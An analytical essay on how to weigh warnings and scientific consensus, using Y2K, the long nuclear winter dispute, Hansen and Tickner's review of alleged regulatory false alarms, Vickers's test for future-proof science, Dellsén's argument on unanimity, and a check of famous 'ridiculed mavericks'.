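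A British consultancy tested 4,000 popular software packages and found that 64.2 percent could produce wrong results, though some made only occasional mistakes, according to Prospect's *The year 2000 bomb*. Faults were much rarer in industrial equipment. The food company Kraft tested 832 controllers and found that only 83 used dates. About 4 percent of those had a fault, or roughly three controllers, which is 0.4 percent of the total. The Senate committee reported that the expected failure rate for embedded chips fell from 2–3 percent to 0.001 percent late in 1999.

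The committee still judged the spending justified, because the evidence in 1998 and early 1999 had pointed to a grave risk. This is a fair defence of the decision to start, but a weaker one of later spending, as the evidence became more reassuring. The committee had also spent two years urging people to act, so it was partly judging its own work, as Thomas and Quiggin were.

Finding a fault in one machine during a test does not show how well people would manage without that machine. A near miss can provide some of that information. On 31 December 1996, a control program at an aluminium plant subtracted the day of the year, 366, from 366. It could not handle the resulting zero and shut the plant down, damaging equipment. A sister plant in Tasmania ran the same software, but its operators heard about the shutdown in time to override the program by hand. This date fault was different from the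 two-digit year problem, but the comparison between the plants is unusually clear. It shows that such a fault could do expensive damage and that a few hours' warning could be enough to prevent it.

The tests support the claim that serious disruption would follow without repairs, but only for some important systems. The experience of Italy and of small firms refutes the official predictions of severe trouble wherever people had done little. What would have happened if nobody anywhere had repaired anything is unknown, because no country was in that position.

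Quiggin accepted that critical systems needed repair, so the remaining disagreement is about the other systems. Waiting for a system to fail before repairing it works well for a cash register that stops, because a cashier notices at once. It worked badly in Sheffield, where the program kept running and its wrong results looked normal.

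## Nuclear winter: simulation where the test must never be run

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war might cause. Only such a war could test the whole claim, so for more than forty years scientists have tested parts of it with evidence from wartime bombings, volcanoes, oil fires and forest fires. The Y2K warnings were easier to check, because some firms and countries left their computers unrepaired in 1999 and people could see what happened to them.

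### From burning cities to failed harvests

Nuclear explosions start fires. Where there is enough to burn, the fires can merge into a firestorm, which sucks in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upward. Rain soon washes the soot in the smoke out of the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere. But soot that reaches the stratosphere, where there is no rain, can stay for years, spread around the globe, and absorb enough sunlight to cool the surface and ruin harvests.

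*Public health and nuclear winter* defines nuclear winter strictly as cooling so severe that summers are as cold as winters, and more broadly to include milder cooling. A nuclear war might therefore cause nuclear winter in the broader sense but not the strict one. Each step in the causal chain also has its own evidence.

| Link | What supports it | What is uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cities burn | The bombing of Hiroshima and other cities in the Second World War | Which targets commanders would choose, and how much fuel modern cities contain |
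| Fires merge into firestorms | Firestorms in Hiroshima, Hamburg and Dresden, though not in Nagasaki | How much fuel a firestorm needs, and how well rubble burns |
| Soot rises above the rain | Sightings of the Hiroshima smoke, and forest-fire smoke in the stratosphere | How high smoke from cities rises, and how much of it rain removes on the way |
| Soot stays up | Measurements of volcanic particles and forest-fire smoke | How quickly ozone breaks smoke down |
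| The surface cools | Cooling after volcanic eruptions, and climate models | How clouds and oceans respond to such a large change |
| Harvests fail | Crop models, and crop failures after the largest eruptions | How farmers, traders and governments would respond |

The amount of soot that matters is a product of several quantities:

soot aloft = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of fuel that becomes soot × share of soot that gets above the rain

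The Hiroshima fire burned about 13 square kilometres, with roughly 100 kilograms of fuel per square metre, or 1.3 million tons in total. If 1.6 percent of the fuel became soot, the fire produced about 20,000 tons, which matches a common estimate. An error in any factor changes the result proportionally, so halving two of them cuts the soot to a quarter.

### The 1983 study and "nuclear autumn"

In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks were calculating how much ozone a nuclear war would destroy. They found little ozone loss, because smaller warheads had replaced the largest bombs, but they realised that smoke from the fires could block much of the sunlight. Other scientists took up the idea at once, according to *Nuclear winter* (Martin, 1988), a sociologist's study of the dispute.

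Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), including the astronomer Carl Sagan, calculated the cooling in *Nuclear winter*, published in *Science* that December. In many simulated wars of several thousand megatons (a megaton is the explosive power of a million tons of TNT), average light levels fell to a few percent of normal and land temperatures fell to between −15 and −25 °C.

The team used models developed to study volcanic eruptions. In *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday newspaper supplement Parade, Sagan (1983) reported that their calculations agreed well with the cooling measured after major eruptions. This was a real test, but the cooling was generally a fraction of a degree, and volcanic particles mostly scatter sunlight, whereas soot absorbs it. The test therefore supports the direction of the predicted change more than its size.

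The 1983 model also treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to carry warmth from the oceans to the land. Turco and colleagues mentioned in their text that the oceans would moderate the cooling, but most readers remembered the land temperatures in the abstract. Three-dimensional models, which include winds, predicted milder cooling. Thompson and Schneider (1986), in *Nuclear winter reappraised*, concluded that the likely effects were closer to a "nuclear autumn". They did not think this refuted the basic idea, because a cold spell in the growing season can destroy a crop even without frost in July.

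People on both sides then declared the question closed, though later research has not justified their confidence. Seitz (1986) wrote in a Wall Street Journal article, *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'*, that the theory had been "laid to rest" alongside the "Population Bomb". Malone wrote in *Nuclear Winter*, a letter replying to a 1989 magazine article, that the issue had been "actually resolved in 1985" by 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. Their study had concluded that more people might die in countries outside the war than in those fighting it.

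### Charges of politics on both sides

Sagan publicized the theory before the evidence for it was published. His article reached *Parade*'s 30 million readers at the end of October 1983, the day before a conference with a television link to Moscow and nearly two months before the paper appeared in *Science*. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) drew the "apparently inescapable conclusion" that governments must cut their nuclear arsenals to a small fraction of their current size.

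Martin argues that several technical choices in the 1983 work favoured the worst case. One widely quoted result was that a war of only 100 megatons could cause nuclear winter. That scenario involved 1,000 bombs and the burning of a vast number of cities, but Martin thought any militarily realistic use of 100 megatons would burn relatively few. A companion paper led by Paul Ehrlich raised the possibility of human extinction in its summary and conclusion but did not discuss it in the main text. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) quotes George Rathjens of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who called nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember.

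The critics had political preferences too, and they had built no models of their own. Some argued that large eruptions had done little harm, overlooking the difference between volcanic dust and soot. Seitz, who favoured maintaining American military strength, called the theory politically motivated. Turco replied that Seitz was "actually a stock investment consultant", which Martin found inaccurate. The US Department of Defense took nuclear winter seriously but decided it confirmed the need for a strong military.

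The insults reflected a disagreement about what a scientist should have to prove. Turco and Ehrlich wanted to show that a catastrophe was possible, while their critics wanted to know the most likely outcome. Someone deciding how many weapons to keep needs to know both, and a worst case misleads readers only if they mistake it for a best estimate. Martin also found that nearly all the main figures who had taken part in earlier environmental disputes had kept the same assumptions about how fragile nature is. By Goldman's reasoning, an opinion is weak evidence if the person would have held it anyway.

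### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, during the Gulf War, the prospect of burning oil wells in Kuwait gave the theory a public test. Sagan said on the television programme Nightline that the effects would be like those of the 1815 Tambora eruption, which led to a "year without a summer", and that crops might fail in South Asia and perhaps across much of the Northern Hemisphere. A week later, according to *Kuwait Fires Failed To Bring Doomsday* (1992), he wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the smoke could demonstrate the theory.

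Zimmer (1992), in the magazine Discover, reports that Turco expected smoke to reach the upper troposphere and cool the Middle East by as much as 5 °F (about 3 °C) on average. The main concern was the Asian monsoon, which depends on summer heat over Tibet to draw in moist air from the ocean. Other forecasters were less worried. Richard Small, at a California think tank, assumed less smoke and predicted that most of it would rise only about 3 km. British and German teams expected local cooling and a normal monsoon.

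Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells and other oil installations. Two research aircraft flew through the smoke in May and June 1991, and Hobbs and Radke reported in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires* that it absorbed 75 to 80 percent of the sunlight in parts of the Gulf. Kuwait was sometimes 11 °C colder than normal. But the aircraft found no smoke above about 6 km, and the stratosphere began at about 13 km. The fires emitted about 3,400 tons of soot a day, roughly a twentieth of some worst-case predictions. The smoke was also less black than expected, partly because salt from the wells made up about 30 percent of its particles. Water condensed easily on the particles, so clouds and rain probably removed them within days. The monsoon came, and the smoke had no significant effect on the global climate.

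Small and the British and German teams had predicted the fires' effects much more accurately than Sagan and Turco. Turco said afterwards that comparisons with nuclear winter were irrelevant, because the fires produced less than 1 percent as much smoke as a full-scale nuclear war would. But Sagan had presented the fires as a possible demonstration of the theory, so the smoke's failure to rise high is at least weak evidence against it.

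The Kuwait oil fires are better evidence about some links in the nuclear winter argument than others. In their latest calculations before the fires, the nuclear winter researchers had assumed that 3 to 10 percent of the mass of burning petroleum becomes soot, with an average of 6 percent. Hobbs and Radke measured 0.3 to 0.6 percent in the combined plumes, and 1.6 and 2.8 percent in two burning pools of oil, which are more like the oil fires of a nuclear war. Petroleum accounted for about a third of the soot in those calculations, so replacing 6 percent with the pools' average of 2.2 percent would cut the total by about a fifth. The low height of the smoke is weaker evidence about cities, because separate wells spread across a desert do not form a firestorm. The fires showed that some forecasters had been overconfident and that some assumptions about smoke were wrong, but they could not test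 the link that later became the most disputed.

### The modern dispute over soot

In 2007 Alan Robock of Rutgers University and colleagues used a modern climate model to simulate a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 Hiroshima-sized bombs over the other's cities. They assumed the war would put 5 million tons of soot into the upper troposphere, or 50,000 tons per bomb, two and a half times the estimate for Hiroshima. In the simulation, sunlight heated the soot, which rose into the stratosphere. The average global temperature fell by about 1.25 °C, and some cooling remained a decade later.

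Robock and colleagues also simulated a full-scale war with 150 million tons of soot, which cooled the world by 7 to 8 °C on average and some inland regions by much more. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) notes that this was the first such study to couple the atmosphere to a full ocean model and to run for a decade. The amount of smoke and the height it reaches remained major uncertainties, because the researchers had supplied both as inputs.

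In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at the US weapons laboratory in Los Alamos simulated the fire from one bomb in detail and scaled the result up to 100. Their fires produced about 3.7 million tons of soot, not far below Robock's 5 million, but the great majority of it never rose above about 12 km. Rain then removed most of it, and the climate effects were much smaller. When they instead started their climate model with Robock's 5 million tons in the upper troposphere, they got cooling similar to his. The two groups therefore disagreed mainly about the share of soot that gets above the rain.

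Robock and colleagues replied in 2019 that Reisner's simulated fire had never become a firestorm and that the simulation had left out moisture in the air. Reisner's group ran it again with much more fuel, using 40 kilograms per square metre in one run, about the minimum for a firestorm, and more than 700 in another. The share of soot that rose high enough to affect the climate did not increase much.

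The missing moisture is a serious problem, and some simple arithmetic shows why. The air around a plume typically gets about 6 °C colder with each kilometre of height, but dry air cools by about 10 °C per kilometre as it rises. A dry plume therefore loses 4 °C of its advantage over its surroundings with every kilometre. To climb from 1 km to a stratosphere that begins at 15 km, as in the tropics, it has to start

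14 × 4 = 56 °C

hotter than the surrounding air, and hotter still if it mixes with that air on the way up. Simulated dry plumes above burning cities have less than half the extra heat they would need. In a moist plume, water vapour condenses and releases heat, and simulated moist plumes do reach the stratosphere. When a group at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory included condensation in 2020, soot collected at about 15 km. Without condensation it stopped at about 8 km.

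That doesn't settle the dispute in Robock's favour, because the Livermore group assumed that every bomb starts a large fire, and condensation also produces rain, which can wash out the soot. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) added moisture to Reisner's weather conditions, but none of its fires became a firestorm either. The fuel in that model was logging debris, most of which burned within minutes.

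A note in the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that bombed Hiroshima, recently provided some direct evidence. The navigator wrote "CLOUD GONE" 97 minutes after the explosion, when the aircraft was about 757 km away at an altitude of 7.4 km. *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) describes how David Romps and colleagues used the note to estimate the height of the smoke. A military memorandum from that day says that haze, not the curve of the Earth, limited the crew's view, so the top of the cloud must still have been above the horizon.

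If light travelled in straight lines, the horizon would have been about 308 km from the aircraft, and a cloud 449 km beyond it would have had to be about 16 km high to be visible. Air bends light around the curve of the Earth, so a lower cloud could also have been visible. After allowing for this and for errors in the aircraft's position, Romps and colleagues concluded with 95 percent confidence that the smoke had reached at least 11.3 km. Tokai (2010), *Research by Hiroshima City University reveals mushroom cloud reached height*, reported an earlier analysis of photographs that put the top of the mushroom cloud at about 16 km.

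A height of 11.3 km is in the upper troposphere, where Robock and colleagues had placed their soot, so the result supports their choice and counts against simulations in which city smoke stays low. But the log records the height of the cloud top, not the amount of soot in the cloud, which the groups disagree about.

### Forest-fire smoke in the stratosphere

Forest fires provide better evidence of what happens to smoke once it is that high. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia created a thundercloud that carried smoke up to about 12 km. According to Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating*, black carbon in the smoke then absorbed sunlight and lifted the smoke higher, and satellites tracked it for eight months. Researchers studying a rising plume normally consider only the updrafts from the fire's heat, according to National Geographic, although Hobbs and Radke had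 already seen sunlight lift smoke slightly over Kuwait. Smoke from Australian fires in 2019 and 2020 rose even higher, with one plume reaching about 35 km.

These observations confirm that sunlight can lift smoke well into the stratosphere, as it does in nuclear winter models, but they also revealed some errors in the models. The science magazine Eos reports that simulations of the 2017 smoke closely matched the observations when they assumed a certain amount of black carbon, and that models need to include how ozone breaks down smoke to predict how long it lasts. The smoke also contained a lot of organic matter, which earlier nuclear winter models had left out. Estimates of the smoke that reached the stratosphere in 2017 range from 0.03 to 0.3 million tons, so using it to predict the effects of 5 million tons, let alone 150 million, is a large extrapolation.

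Researchers are now collecting better measurements. In August 2026 an aircraft on a NASA mission flew into smoke from the Widemouth 2 fire at about 12 km, a height from which forecast models rarely have data.

### From cooling to famine

The most alarming recent figures concern food. *Extinction of the human species* cites a 2022 estimate by Lili Xia and colleagues that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The India-Pakistan figure is for a war with more and larger bombs than in Robock's 2007 scenario.

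Xia and colleagues fed the output of climate models into models of crops and fisheries, then calculated how many people the remaining food could support if countries stopped trading it. Their estimate therefore depends on uncertain assumptions about soot, as well as assumptions about how people would behave. Ehrlich's famine forecast failed largely because farmers changed what they planted. Martin made a similar objection to the 1983 work, which had not considered that people in rich countries could eat grain instead of meat. But after a nuclear war, farmers would have months to adapt, rather than the years they had to adopt new wheat varieties, and they might have no fuel or fertiliser.

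Brian Toon, one of the 1983 team, noted in the abstract of an October lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), that estimates of deaths range from none to the whole population of the Earth. He considers deaths from blast and burns relatively easy to calculate and those from environmental change difficult to predict.

### What agreement between models can show

The US Congress asked for an independent review, which the National Academies published as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The review committee ran no models of its own. It found the greatest uncertainty in the first and last steps of the causal chain, the fires and their emissions and the effects on society. Nobody has good maps of the fuel in cities, existing models are often inadequate for intense urban fires, and the amount of soot that rain removes is a major unknown. The committee was more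 confident about how sunlight and soot affect temperature, though estimates of the ocean's response rely on a single model.

The committee also criticised the wars researchers had chosen to simulate. Many earlier studies simulated the explosion of tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than countries now possess, and some assumed that a country would use its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. It proposed four new scenarios, of 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, and recommended that several groups run their models on the same inputs and compare the results.

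Such comparisons test only the parts that the groups calculate separately. Reisner's group doubted Robock's conclusion and would have had good reason to point out an error in the climate calculation, but it found a similar cooling from the same soot. This is strong evidence that the soot would cause about that much cooling. It is not evidence that a war would put 5 million tons of soot into the upper atmosphere, because both groups took that figure as given.

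Later studies often start from the same assumed amounts of soot. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), for example, calculates the harm to health from existing simulations with 5 and 150 million tons. Studies of oceans, crops and fisheries use the same amounts, and a reader could count each as a separate finding of catastrophe. If the true amount is a tenth as large, they are all wrong for the same reason. In Goldman's formula, each contributes a factor of about 1 on the question of soot, however careful its analysis of the consequences.

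Nuclear winter is therefore unresolved, and a tally of past warnings should not count it as either a success or a false alarm. There is good evidence that millions of tons of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet for years, and fairly good evidence that smoke can rise there and stay for months. The evidence is much weaker on how many cities would burn in firestorms and how much of their soot would escape being washed out by rain. The temperatures predicted in 1983 for wars of a few thousand megatons now look too low, since better models gave milder cooling. It is still unclear whether a smaller war would cause a global famine, because both groups' models could produce either result depending on the amount of soot.

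Better data could reduce some of this uncertainty without a war. *COMBUST* (2025) maps the combustible mass of buildings across the mainland United States from 1975 to 2020, the kind of data the fire models lacked. It doesn't cover India or Pakistan, where researchers have set the regional war they argue about most.

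## Counts of past warnings and of overturned consensus

Several researchers have tried to count cases rather than rely on famous ones. Some collected warnings of danger and asked how many were false alarms. Others studied scientific beliefs, or the people who defied them, and asked how often the majority was wrong.

### Missed warnings in the *Late lessons* volumes

The best-known collection of missed warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*. The first volume came out in 2001. The second, in 2013, added more hazards, including leaded petrol, mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan and second-hand smoke, as well as newer technologies whose dangers were still uncertain, such as mobile phones. In most of the historical cases, someone gave an early warning that nobody acted on.

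The agency chose the topics with the help of an advisory board, its scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy devoted to occupational and environmental health. It then looked for authors who had already studied each hazard extensively. They knew their subjects well, but people who have spent years on a hazard are unlikely to conclude that it was trivial. The collection is good evidence that authorities sometimes ignore sound warnings for decades, but it cannot show how often they do, because it leaves out the warnings they were right to ignore.

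The 2001 volume's editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but received none they thought suitable. For the 2013 volume, they commissioned a chapter on the subject.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it, often argue that it leads to rules against dangers that do not exist. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) examined how often that had happened. Hansen and Tickner updated the study six years later in a chapter, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. Its lead author is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climate scientist James Hansen.

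They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them from a few books by critics of regulation and other writers on health scares. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization, then against national reviews if there were no international ones, and finally against journal articles.

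To count as a "regulatory false positive", a case had to meet two conditions. A government must have suspected a risk and taken measures against it, and later evidence must have shown with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the risk originally suspected. They took high confidence to mean a probability of at least 67 percent. The chapter's list of cases gives these totals:

| Category | Cases | What puts a case there | Example |
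| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Real risk | 28 | Evidence of both a hazard and exposure to it | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Uncertain or disputed evidence | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | An alarm, but no government rule | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | The same thing poses some other danger | Second-hand smoke and breast cancer |
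| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk would increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | A government rule, and high confidence of no harm | Swine flu in 1976 |

In January 1976, a new swine flu virus made twelve soldiers ill at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country, but the feared epidemic never came. Officials suspended the programme in December, after about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine, because vaccinated people were developing Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, more often than others. By then doctors had reported 107 cases of the syndrome and six deaths.

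The other three false positives did less harm. In 1977 the United States required warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which causes bladder cancer in rats, but researchers later concluded that it does not do so in people. American regulators held back approval of irradiated food for about twenty years after some animal studies found ill effects. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungal disease to destroy much of the harvest again. The disease returned but caused much less damage.

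Hansen and Tickner argue that most of these decisions were reasonable at the time. Nobody in 1977 could have known that the cancer mechanism in rats would prove irrelevant to humans. In 1976 influenza specialists believed that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic. If they had put the chance of a pandemic at one in ten, the most likely result would have been no pandemic, even if their estimate was right. A count of outcomes therefore cannot show whether the officials misjudged the odds.

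### Why the false-alarm rate is not 4 in 88

Hansen and Tickner conclude that false positives are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. The 88 cases cannot support a false-positive rate, including the figure of about 5 percent that they might suggest.

Hansen and Tickner's definition leaves out any false alarm that did not lead to a rule. In 1998 a small study of 12 children suggested a link between the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism. Large studies found no such link, and ten of the original authors withdrew their support for that interpretation. Vaccination rates in Britain had fallen in the meantime. This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but it does not count as a regulatory false positive because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. The restriction makes sense for a study of over-regulation, but it excludes the false alarms that regulators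 correctly resisted. Hansen and Tickner describe rule-making as slow and burdensome, so the warnings that lead to rules are probably sounder than the rest.

The 32 undecided cases are a bigger problem, because it is very hard to prove that something is harmless. The International Agency for Research on Cancer, for example, had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. Many false alarms may therefore remain undecided for a long time, while a real danger leaves the category as soon as the harm becomes clear.

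Some other verdicts depend on which claim one judges. The claim that second-hand smoke causes breast cancer is not a false positive in this scheme, because second-hand smoke causes other harm. Hansen and Tickner defended the slowdown in building American nuclear plants partly by citing the high cost of nuclear electricity, which is a good reason not to build a plant but not a danger to health. Acid rain counts as a real risk because it damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce and fir in the eastern United States. The same official assessment found no known damage to most forests, so a warning about forests in general would count as only partly correct.

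A recount can show how much these choices matter. For simplicity, it leaves out the 13 cases classed as too narrow or as trade-offs, so 75 remain. The MMR scare is the only one of the 11 unregulated alarms that the chapter argues in detail was baseless. At least one other, about the Dalkon Shield contraceptive device, was sound, because the device injured many women. The remaining nine could be counted as either sound or baseless.

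| How the cases are counted | False alarms | Cases | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 4 | 88 | 5% |
| Decided cases only, with MMR added as false and the Dalkon Shield as real | 5 | 34 | 15% |
| The same, with the nine other unregulated alarms as false | 14 | 43 | 33% |
| All 75 cases, if the nine and the 32 undecided ones are real | 5 | 75 | 7% |
| All 75 cases, if the nine and the 32 undecided ones are false | 46 | 75 | 61% |

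Even a correct figure would apply only to warnings that somebody had publicly called false. The list lacks many sound warnings because nobody attacks a warning that everyone accepts. It also lacks minor scares that faded before any critic wrote about them. These omissions push the rate in opposite directions, and the list does not show which effect is larger.

The review is more useful as a test of the critics, who had called all 88 warnings false or exaggerated. Hansen and Tickner found evidence of a real danger in 28 cases, including ozone depletion and global warming. If they are roughly right, a warning's appearance in a book of environmental myths is weak evidence that the warning is a myth.

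### Cox's criticism

Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the attempt to count but disputed the verdicts, objecting that the review had labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For instance, he said it treated statistical associations between an exposure and a disease as proof of causation, and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. He also said it took the assumption that children swallow contaminated soil as evidence that the feared danger from dioxin was real. Cox argued that even a nonexistent risk could pass as real by such standards, which might be why the review found so few false positives.

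Hansen and his co-authors replied in the same issue. In the 2013 chapter, Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting is partly subjective and that other researchers might classify the cases somewhat differently, but they remain confident that genuine false positives are rare in the literature.

The published table labels each case but doesn't give the reasons, which are mostly in Hansen's master's thesis. The cases it labels real risks include the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate and homocysteine, an amino acid in the blood that some researchers have linked to heart disease. Cox's complaint seems most plausible for entries like these, and least plausible for asbestos in schools or the ozone layer. If half of the 28 real risks belonged among the undecided cases, the share of false alarms among decided cases would rise from 15–33 percent to 25–48 percent. The people who classified the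 cases also had a view on the precautionary principle, as did the people who made the original accusations.

### Vickers's test for a lasting consensus

Counting overturned consensus is harder, because one must first establish that a consensus existed. In *What is future-proof science?*, the philosopher Peter Vickers (2022) proposes a test for the strongest kind of consensus, which an outsider can apply without judging the evidence. The scientific community concerned must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95 percent of its members must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. He says that no claim that met this standard "has ever been overturned, despite enormous opportunity". People who distrust science often argue that scientists were sure in the past and turned out to be wrong. By his account, none of those cases met the standard.

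The test applies to specific statements, not to whole fields. "Smoking causes cancer" passes, although researchers still argue about the exact mechanism. In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts?*, a reply to three reviewers, Vickers explains that a statement can be worded to survive any likely change in the details. Such caution makes a claim safer but less useful to someone deciding how to respond to a warning. People who agree that carbon dioxide warms the climate may still disagree about how much and how soon.

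Vickers argues that the long-held belief that continents do not move, an apparent counterexample, met neither condition, because the geologists who held it were neither unanimous enough nor diverse enough. The differences between American, European and southern-hemisphere geologists support him on the first point. David Harker, one of the reviewers, answered that history could easily have gone differently. If geologists elsewhere had agreed with the Americans, a false claim might have passed the test. Vickers replied that what matters is that no false claim has actually passed. But a near miss is still evidence that one could pass in future.

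Nineteenth-century physics is a harder case, because almost every physicist then accepted principles that relativity and quantum theory later replaced. Vickers excludes it because the physicists of the time were a small group of wealthy white men from a few Western countries. He adds that he can require as much diversity as he likes, since his criterion is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, and a claim that fails it may still be true. The logic is sound, but if he can raise the requirement whenever a counterexample appears, the absence of counterexamples is weaker evidence for his criterion.

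Mößner (2023), in *Science evaluation and future-proof science*, points out that Vickers's condition calls for a diversity of perspectives, which a mixture of sexes and ethnic backgrounds does not guarantee. She also asks whether his emphasis on gender would mean that scientists could not have agreed on any facts before universities admitted women. Another reviewer, Inmaculada de Melo-Martín, objected that the condition is circular, because one would have to know which claims are secure to tell how much diversity is enough. Vickers has a good answer. Satellites now measure the continents moving, so we can know that they move without asking how diverse geologists are, and we can use such cases to learn which communities deserve trust.

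"Enormous opportunity" also has no numerical definition. Vickers's book lists 30 specific facts as examples. If 30 independent claims had passed the test and each had a 10 percent chance of being overturned, the chance that all of them would survive would be 0.9^30, or about 4 percent. A clean record for 30 claims would therefore be fairly good evidence that the risk is below 10 percent, but it could not rule out a risk of 3 percent. Bringing the limit down to 1 percent would take about 300 claims. Vickers also chose his 30 as good examples. Many communities became large and diverse only recently, so mistakes on questions with slow feedback may not have had enough time to come to light.

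It is also hard to know when agreement has reached 95 percent. Vickers suggests looking for signs of debate at the relevant conferences and in reputable journals. Mößner doubts that outsiders can easily identify those conferences, and warns that publication and citation counts are poor measures of quality. She notes that the physicist Peter Higgs scores 9 on one common citation index, while Stephen Hawking scores 76.

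A direct survey would be better. *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion* (Vickers, Adamo and colleagues, 2024) describes a network for this purpose. A coordinator at each institution emails colleagues a single statement and asks how far they agree with it. Answering takes about ten seconds. In June 2023 the group invited 20,085 scientists to take part. Repeated surveys would give future historians the record of opinion that they lack for the geologists of the 1920s.

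None of the overturned beliefs in the six disputes clearly met Vickers's standard. This supports his case, but it also means that an outsider who applied the standard at the time would have learned nothing about who was right. Because the standard is sufficient but not necessary, it gives no guidance when 80 percent of specialists agree, or when nobody has surveyed them.

### What a few dissenters tell an outsider

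Vickers asks for 95 percent agreement. Dellsén, in *Consensus versus Unanimity*, argues that 100 percent is often worse, because people may all agree either because the evidence persuaded them or because they went along with the majority. In the early 1900s the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, which he called N-rays. Several other French physicists then reported seeing it, although it did not exist. A few dissenters are a sign that people in the field can still disagree.

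Dellsén imagines a field of 100 experts in which an outsider already knows that at least 51 accept a theory. Let T be the theory, and let G stand for groupthink, in which nearly all the others simply copy the majority. If E is the final number of experts who accept the theory, the likelihood ratio is

P(E | T) / P(E | not T) = [P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | T and not G) × P(not G)] / [P(E | G) × P(G) + P(E | not T and not G) × P(not G)]

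The same first term appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the ratio gets closer to 1 as that term grows, as with the follower in Goldman's formula.

In Dellsén's example, the outsider gives groupthink a probability of only 1 percent. Without groupthink, each of the other 49 experts has a 90 percent chance of accepting a true theory and a 10 percent chance of accepting a false one. The chance that all 49 independently accept a true theory is then 0.9^49, or about 0.6 percent. Unanimity without groupthink would be so unusual that groupthink becomes a serious possibility. Dellsén found that agreement by 95 of the 100 experts supports the theory most, and that agreement by all 100 supports it only about as much as agreement by 86.

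The result depends heavily on how reliable the experts are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that groupthink leads to full agreement 30 percent of the time and to exactly 95 supporters 2 percent of the time. The likelihood ratios for the theory are then roughly as follows.

| Chance that an independent expert judges correctly | All 100 agree | Exactly 95 agree |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 90 percent | 3 | 900 |
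| 99 percent | 200 | 1.6 |

If experts are almost never wrong, unanimity is to be expected and five dissenters are a bad sign for the consensus. Dellsén therefore excludes questions that are no longer in serious doubt, such as whether the Earth is round. On questions with slow feedback, each expert is more likely to be wrong, so unanimity deserves more suspicion.

The 1976 swine flu decision shows how uninformative a unanimous vote can be. President Ford's experts all voted for mass vaccination, but many of them felt he had already decided and the discussion was a formality. An official advisory committee had hardly discussed one member's proposal to make the vaccine and store it until the danger was clearer.

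In a well-known study of climate research, 97.1 percent of the abstracts that took a position endorsed human-caused warming, 1.9 percent rejected it and 1 percent expressed uncertainty. Dellsén thinks the existence of this small minority should make an outsider more confident that humans are warming the planet, so the argument does not support the dissenters' own view. But the argument is based on probability theory, and its numbers are assumptions. To test it, a historian would have to compare how often unanimous and nearly unanimous beliefs were later overturned.

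### Ten mavericks and 363 medical trials

In *Learning To Love Scientific Consensus* (Slate Star Codex, 2017), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander checked the first ten entries in a popular online list of scientists supposedly ridiculed by their colleagues before being proved right. He gave each entry a point if the story held up.

Alexander gave only two a full point. The physicist Hannes Alfvén argued that electrically charged gas matters greatly in space, and other scientists ignored his ideas for thirty years. The geologist J Harlen Bretz endured decades of scorn for proposing that a gigantic flood had carved the landscape of eastern Washington state. Alexander gave half a point each to Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar, whose early work on black holes the astronomer Arthur Eddington fiercely attacked, and to Ernst Chladni, who studied meteorites. The total was three points out of ten.

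The other six faced much less opposition than the list claimed. Svante Arrhenius, who later calculated the effect of carbon dioxide on the climate, barely passed his doctorate with a theory that dissolved substances split into charged particles. But leading chemists admired the work at once, and one travelled to Sweden to recruit him. Robert Bakker, who argued that dinosaurs were warm-blooded, had learned the idea from his professor at Yale. The list's compiler admitted that the discoverers of the structure of DNA had not been ridiculed.

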